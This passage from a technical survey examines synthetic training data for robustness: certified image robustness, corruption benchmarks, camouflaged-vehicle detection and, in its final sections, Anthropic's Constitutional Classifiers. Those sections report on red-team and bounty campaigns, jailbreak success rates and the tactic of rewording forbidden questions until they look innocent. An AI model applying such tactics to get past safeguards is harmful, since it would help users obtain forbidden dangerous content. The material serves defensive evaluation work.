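The earlier guarantee for robust accuracy at a fixed budget, which requires an extra budget $t$ on the proxy and subtracts $\mathsf{cwd}(D,\tilde D)/t$, also holds for certified accuracy with these two methods. It holds because moving an input by a distance $s$ changes its certified radius by at most $s$ (for smoothing, if we ignore sampling error).

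Suppose we certify synthetic images at 72/255 to get a guarantee for real images at 36/255. Even with a perfect proxy, the guarantee would be about 11 points too low, because BRONet's certified accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images is 78.3% at 36/255 but only 67.4% at 72/255. For the subtracted term to lower the guarantee by at most another 5 points, the cwd would have to be at most 1.8/255, or about 0.007. No available method could show that the cwd is that small.

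A small real test set is far more informative. With 500 labelled real images and a certified accuracy of about 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, and calculating it requires no assumption about the generator.

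## Synthetic training data for other kinds of robustness

Synthetic data can also help against threats other than small changes to pixels. Researchers have used it to train classifiers for blurred and noisy images, detectors of camouflaged vehicles, and filters that protect language models. In these cases, the distance between the training data and the data encountered in use either predicts the results poorly or has never been measured.

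### Noise, blur and other corruptions

A corruption is a change to an image, such as noise, blur or fog, that isn't designed to fool the classifier. Corruption robustness is the average accuracy over a fixed list of corruptions. The usual test for CIFAR-10 applies 15 corruptions to the test images, each at five strengths, and CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have similar tests.

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combined synthetic images with style transfer, which gives an image the colours and textures of a painting. They reasoned that diffusion models generate shapes well but get some textures wrong, so replacing the textures should help more than it hurts. They used the million-image sets that Wang and colleagues released. Each epoch had as many images as the original training set, so adding synthetic images didn't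 lengthen training.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of a small wide residual network on corrupted images. TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation or a colour change, to each training image. Each figure is from the best of three runs.

| Other augmentation | CIFAR-100, original only | CIFAR-100, with synthetic | TinyImageNet, original only | TinyImageNet, with synthetic |
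|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 52.0 | 24.6 | 33.7 |
| Style transfer | 62.3 | 63.7 | 34.8 | 39.2 |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9 | 67.1 | 39.4 | 45.6 |
| Both | 70.1 | 71.6 | 44.4 | 48.0 |

Synthetic images helped in every row, but most when there was no other augmentation. On CIFAR-100, they added 3.1 points without other augmentation and 1.2 to 1.5 points with it. TrivialAugment alone added 17 points. The gains were larger on TinyImageNet, probably in part because the generator was trained on ImageNet.

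Without other augmentation, the synthetic images seem to have made the network better in general rather than more resistant to corruption. Accuracy on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 images rose by 2.8 points, almost as much as accuracy on corrupted ones. This makes sense, because ordinary synthetic images are no blurrier or noisier than the originals.

Siedel and colleagues also varied the share of synthetic images. With style transfer and TrivialAugment, the best share was about 50% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 60% on TinyImageNet, so $p$ was 0.5 or 0.4. Other strong augmentations lowered both the best share and the gain from adding synthetic images. Some of the mixture bounds predict an optimum between the extremes, but the exact values are doubtful because Siedel and colleagues chose them using held-out training images that the generator had already seen. They acknowledge that this favours synthetic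 data.

#### What takes the place of distance

Siedel and colleagues used FID to measure how far the synthetic images were from the originals, and found that it predicted their usefulness poorly. With 70% synthetic images on CIFAR-100, stylizing 40% of the synthetic images gave the highest accuracy and stylizing 50% gave the highest corruption robustness, even though this raised the FID from 3.3 to 9.6 and 13.1, respectively. But FID compares the synthetic images with uncorrupted photographs, so there was little reason to expect it to predict accuracy on corrupted ones.

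Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed a measure that works better for augmentations. They describe each transformation by the average change it makes to a network's features. They then sample 100,000 transformations from an augmentation method and measure the distance from the corruption's average effect to that of the nearest sample. Across networks trained with 512 combinations of augmentations, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

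One of their experiments shows why the nearest sample matters more than the whole distribution. They trained networks on a mix of images with motion blur and images with impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels very bright or dark, and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of noisy training images fell, the distance between the average features of the training and test transformations grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. Mintun and colleagues suggest that networks can memorize rare examples, so a few relevant ones are enough.

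A transport distance would also have grown steadily in this experiment, because it counts all the probability that has to move. The result fits the coverage condition of Gowal and colleagues much better, since that condition can hold even when the relevant images are rare.

### Camouflaged vehicles

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) studied a larger change in appearance. Their 360 training photographs showed military vehicles in 15 classes, all without camouflage. The 303 test photographs showed vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, a covering that changes a vehicle's surface but largely preserves its shape. They used the image editors Flux and Qwen to add camouflage to the training photographs, which gave 1,080 synthetic images. For comparison, they covered parts of the photographs with plain black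 bars.

They then trained a detector on different mixtures of original and altered images, with about the same amount of training each time. The table shows the detector's mean average precision (mAP) on all the camouflaged vehicles, averaged over three runs. mAP runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector names vehicles correctly and locates them accurately.

| Share of altered images | Flux | Qwen | Qwen, fine-tuned | Black bars |
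|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| 25% | 61.4 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 62.6 |
| 50% | 55.5 | 61.5 | 64.9 | 62.8 |
| 75% | 48.6 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 57.8 |
| 100% | 30.0 | 54.9 | 60.5 | 54.7 |

Performance generally fell once more than 25% to 50% of the images were altered. The best mixture raised the score by 13.1 points, and the score on vehicles without camouflage stayed about the same, at 87.7 compared with 86.6. The exact best share of altered images is uncertain, because scores often varied by 2 to 5 points between runs and Stein and colleagues compared the shares on the test set.

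The detector trained only on Flux images scored just 28.4 on vehicles without camouflage, so its main problem wasn't the camouflage. Stein and colleagues think it learned to rely on flaws left by the editor. But blurring the images, refining them with a second diffusion model, or removing the faulty tenth didn't consistently help, so the cause remains unclear.

Neither training set comes from the real distribution, since the detector will have to detect camouflaged vehicles and the original photographs show none. Because both sets are proxies, the shift bound for average robustness is a weighted sum of their distances to the real distribution. This sum is always lowest when only one of the sets is used. In the experiment, however, a mixture of the two scored 69.9, while the originals alone scored 56.8 and the Qwen images alone scored 54.9.

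Stein and colleagues argue that the two sets complement each other. The originals show accurately what the vehicles look like, and the edited images show what camouflage does to them. The distance from each set to the real distribution can't capture how the sets complement each other. Less sampling error probably isn't the main reason for the improvement, because it should also have improved detection without camouflage.

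#### Judging closeness by eye

Stein and colleagues compared the edited images with real camouflage by eye, without computing a distance between them. They judged that both editors produced plausible foliage and netting but unconvincing multi-spectral camouflage. The detection scores are mostly consistent with that judgment. At a 25% share, Qwen images raised the score on foliage from 54.1 to 74.2 and on netting from 60.4 to 74.8, but lowered it on multi-spectral camouflage from 75.4 to 70.9.

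They then fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of images, each a real photograph of multi-spectral camouflage and a copy with the camouflage edited out. With the new images, the score on multi-spectral camouflage rose to 76.5 at a 25% share and 79.8 at 50%. The best share had been zero before fine-tuning, so improving the proxy increased its best share, as the theory of mixtures predicts.

Even black bars, which look nothing like camouflage, raised the overall score by about 6 points, so the alterations didn't need to be realistic to help. With bars at a 50% share, the score on multi-spectral camouflage was 77.3, which is within run-to-run variation of the 75.4 achieved without altered images. Some of the benefit of the edited images also seems to come from practice at recognizing partly hidden vehicles.

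### Safeguards for language models

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a language model to give help its developer has forbidden. A universal jailbreak works for nearly all questions in an area, such as chemical weapons. Anthropic guards its Claude models with separate classifiers that check prompts and answers, and trains these classifiers largely on synthetic text.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated training data from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without safety training wrote prompts for each kind, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers removed accidental refusals and increased the variety by translating the text, rewording it and disguising it in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless prompts collected from contractors. Including the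 synthetic harmless text improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%, because the classifier learned from it where the boundary between harmful and harmless content lay.

#### Tests by people

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. None found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. On a sample of the testers' prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from about 14% to 0.5%. But the prototype was impractical to use because it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

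A later version, designed to block information about chemical weapons, was much more usable. In an automated test with 10,000 generated attacks, it cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. The attacks were synthetic, and Sharma and colleagues had also used them to set the classifiers' thresholds, so the 4.4% may underestimate the success rate of attacks by people.

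People did get through a version that was open to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's web summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants got automatic feedback on their answers, which a real attacker would lack.

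The classifiers' wrongful refusals were concentrated on harmless text that resembles forbidden text. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of users' chemistry conversations. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.5% in an easier one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

#### The next generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the synthetic training data but used a new classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. To save computing time, a simple probe of the language model's internal activations first screens all traffic and passes on only about 5.5% of it.

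Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on this system. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, which let them get answers to more than five of the eight questions. In the previous design, testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The new system is probably more robust, but this comparison alone is fairly weak evidence.

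In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham and colleagues report that their new system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial. They describe this as an 87% drop from the earlier 0.38%, but their own comparison lists 0.073% for the previous design, which makes the drop about a third. They suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers further.

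Outside testers have found large differences between companies' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, found that the estimated cost of jailbreaking four leading models varied by more than a factor of a hundred. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but Computer Weekly writes that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. These tests cover whole systems, so they can't measure how much the synthetic training data contributed.

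#### Closing the gap to real prompts

None of this work measures a distance between synthetic and real prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces an openly available filter built on the same idea, and notes that generated prompts tend to be too clean and uniform. Its developers therefore modelled the style of their synthetic prompts on real ones, and paired each harmful topic with harmless prompts that use similar words. The smaller version of the filter wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven benchmarks.

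*Fence* (2026) describes filters for particular applications, trained on synthetic prompts that a model generated from real users' queries. The validation data were also partly synthetic, but the test sets contained only real queries labelled by people. The test scores therefore measure performance on real queries, although the two sets had only 581 and 200 queries.

### What a bound for text would need

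The transport bound on average robustness works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including text distances such as edit distance, the number of characters that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. The bound would be valid for edit distance but nearly useless against jailbreaks, because an attacker can rewrite every word of a request and keep its purpose, while adding the word "not" can make a harmful request harmless. For images, the usual pixel budgets include every attack under study and are still small enough to preserve the label in nearly all cases, but no edit budget does both for text.

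A useful bound would need a cost $c(x,x')$ for turning one prompt into another. It would have to be low for rewording that keeps a request's purpose, high between harmful and harmless requests, and still obey the triangle inequality. Let $H$ and $\tilde H$ be the distributions of real and synthetic harmful prompts, and $W_c$ the transport distance between them under this cost. Write $B_\varepsilon$ for the share of prompts that the classifier blocks in every rewording of cost up to $\varepsilon$. The argument for robust accuracy at a fixed budget then gives

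$$B_\varepsilon(H)\ge B_{\varepsilon+t}(\tilde H)-\frac{W_c(H,\tilde H)}{t}.$$

Harmless prompts would need a separate bound, because they make up nearly all real traffic but a much smaller share of the training data. Anthropic measured wrongful refusals directly on a sample of real traffic, which is easier in practice than deriving a bound.

Nobody yet has a suitable measure of how much rewording changes a prompt's meaning. Sharma and colleagues check whether the meaning is preserved by comparing an unguarded model's answers to the original and reworded prompts. This test gives only a yes or no, and a series of small changes could pass at every step yet end with a different question. In the first human test, many of the most successful reports came from rewording a forbidden question until it looked innocent, and it was often unclear whether the answers were still harmful.

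Even with a good cost function, determining $B_{\varepsilon+t}(\tilde H)$ would require a proof that covers every allowed rewording. Human testing gives only an upper bound on its value.

Total variation distance would not require a cost function, because the bound based on it holds for any set of attacks. But if synthetic prompts are as easy to tell from real ones as synthetic images are, the distance is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous.

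Both bounds also assume that $H$ is fixed. Attackers choose their prompts after seeing what the classifier blocks, so $H$ can move away from $\tilde H$ once the classifier is in use. A bound would have to hold for every distribution attackers could switch to, or developers would have to keep updating the training data with new attacks.
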